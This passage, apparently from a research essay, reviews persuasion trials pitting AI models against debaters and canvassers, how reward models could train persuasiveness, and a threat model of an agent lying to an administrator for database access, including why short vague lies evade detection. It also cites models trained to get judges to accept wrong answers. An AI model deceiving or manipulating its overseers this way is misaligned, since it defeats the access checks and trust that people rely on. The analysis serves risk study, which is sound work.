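| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
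| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the model that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their one-point improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

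In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The participants gave away real money, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than giving a stranger access to a company's database.

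Most of the effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. The models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### More claims, true or false

The models wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by limiting some of the models to the debaters' length and speed. The limited models did no better than the coached debaters. Since the researchers assigned participants to conditions at random, this is good evidence that length and speed together caused the models' advantage, but the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

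They think the number of factual claims was what mattered. The limit reduced these from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of conversations, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. This part of the evidence is only a correlation between group averages, and a persuader who makes more claims may differ in other ways. The researchers did check one rival explanation, from earlier work by Liu and colleagues that had linked a model's advantage to emphatic words such as "completely". The models in the new trials used fewer of these words than people did.

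False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so success did not require false claims.

An administrator reading email might respond differently from the participants in the trials. Instant replies matter less over email, and a busy reader can skip a 300-word message. The administrator may also know enough to recognize a false claim, while most participants had no quick way to check a statistic about British policy.

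### Training a model to persuade

The models in these trials were ordinary products instructed to persuade by providing information. Developers can also train models to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, describes two ways. In the first, the researchers trained a model to imitate conversations selected from the 9,000 most persuasive in an earlier experiment. In the second, they used 56,283 further conversations about 707 political issues to train a reward model, which predicts from the conversation so far how much each turn will change the listener's belief.

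They report that training of this kind can substantially increase persuasiveness. The first step copies successful conversations and the second only learns to predict them, so neither is reinforcement learning by itself. But reinforcement learning could use the resulting reward model in place of the simulated users in earlier experiments. The reward model has the advantage of having learned from real people's changes of mind.

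Like the reward that Sarkar and colleagues used in *Among Us*, a reward based on belief change would not penalise a claim for being false. If invented claims sound slightly more convincing because the model can fit them to the argument, training will favour them.

The designer could penalize false claims separately. Hackenburg and colleagues already had software that extracted the claims from each message and checked them by searching the web. A penalty based on these checks would work for public facts about immigration or taxes, but it would miss an invented approval, because no web page records whether the agent's owner approved the request.

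### How both results can hold

Saying a lot works in political persuasion. A voter who hears 37 claims can ignore most of them and may still find one that matters to them, even if the model never asked what they care about. The same habit is harmful in MindGames, where two of the nine facts ruin the persuader's case. A model can therefore be an excellent political persuader but bad at finding out what a particular listener thinks.

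A lie to an administrator has something in common with each. The administrator will usually cooperate and may say exactly what evidence would be enough, but every invented detail could expose the lie. If each detail has a 10 percent chance of contradicting something the administrator knows, a message with ten of them has a 65 percent chance of at least one contradiction. A short, vague lie would be safer than the detailed messages that did well in the trials.

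In the trials, the researchers also did much of the work that an agent would have to do for itself. They chose the goal, told the model to persuade and suggested how. They also paid the listeners to take part and connected them to the model. An agent acting on its own needs a reason to involve a person, and must work out whom to contact and get that person to accept that it has a right to ask. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that authentication and verification systems restrict whom a model can reach, however persuasive it is.

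Suppose an agent thinks of writing to an administrator in 1 of 100 tasks, finds the right administrator half of the time, and passes as a legitimate sender in 40 percent of those cases. If it then persuades half of the administrators who believe it is legitimate, the strategy succeeds in 1 of 1,000 tasks. A persuasion trial measures only the last step. Raising the persuasion rate from 50 to 75 percent would increase the total to 1.5 in 1,000, while making the agent write in every task would increase it to 100 in 1,000.

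Reinforcement could produce the second change without improving the agent's social skills. So evidence that models are poor at reading people is less reassuring than it looks if the simple version of the strategy works often enough to earn reward.

How long persuasion lasts matters more for some goals than for others. An administrator who grants access has done what the agent needed, even if they have doubts a week later. An agent that needed someone's support for months would have to keep persuading them, since the follow-up results suggest that a single conversation would not be enough. The trials did not test repeated conversations or whether a model could keep up a false identity.

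### Which skills reinforcement has improved

The best evidence from people concerns single messages. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models better at getting human judges to accept wrong answers. The evidence on conversations is less consistent and comes mainly from simulated partners. The bargaining agents that Lewis and colleagues trained did worse with people after reinforcement learning, and the models that He and colleagues trained on social games became better at hiding, but only from a familiar opponent.

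Comparisons between released models add little evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models also differ in pretraining and size. Reasoning models have usually had more reinforcement learning than other models, and o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 predicted behaviour in SimpleToM much better than GPT-4o did. But o1-preview scored 84 percent, while its successor o1 scored 59 percent and GPT-5 scored 64 percent.

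MindGames could test this directly. Its listener is a program, so a developer could run any number of games and reward each win automatically. At o3's success rate of 6 percent, a group of 16 attempts would include at least one win 63 percent of the time, which is often enough for GRPO to learn from. Many early wins would be lucky, but attempts that began with good questions should win more often, so training would gradually favour asking them.

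A model trained this way might learn to find out what someone believes before deciding what to tell them. Or it might learn only how to question this program, which answers every question truthfully and accepts every statement as true. Testing the model on human listeners before and after training would show which it had learned, especially if some listeners had reason to be suspicious.
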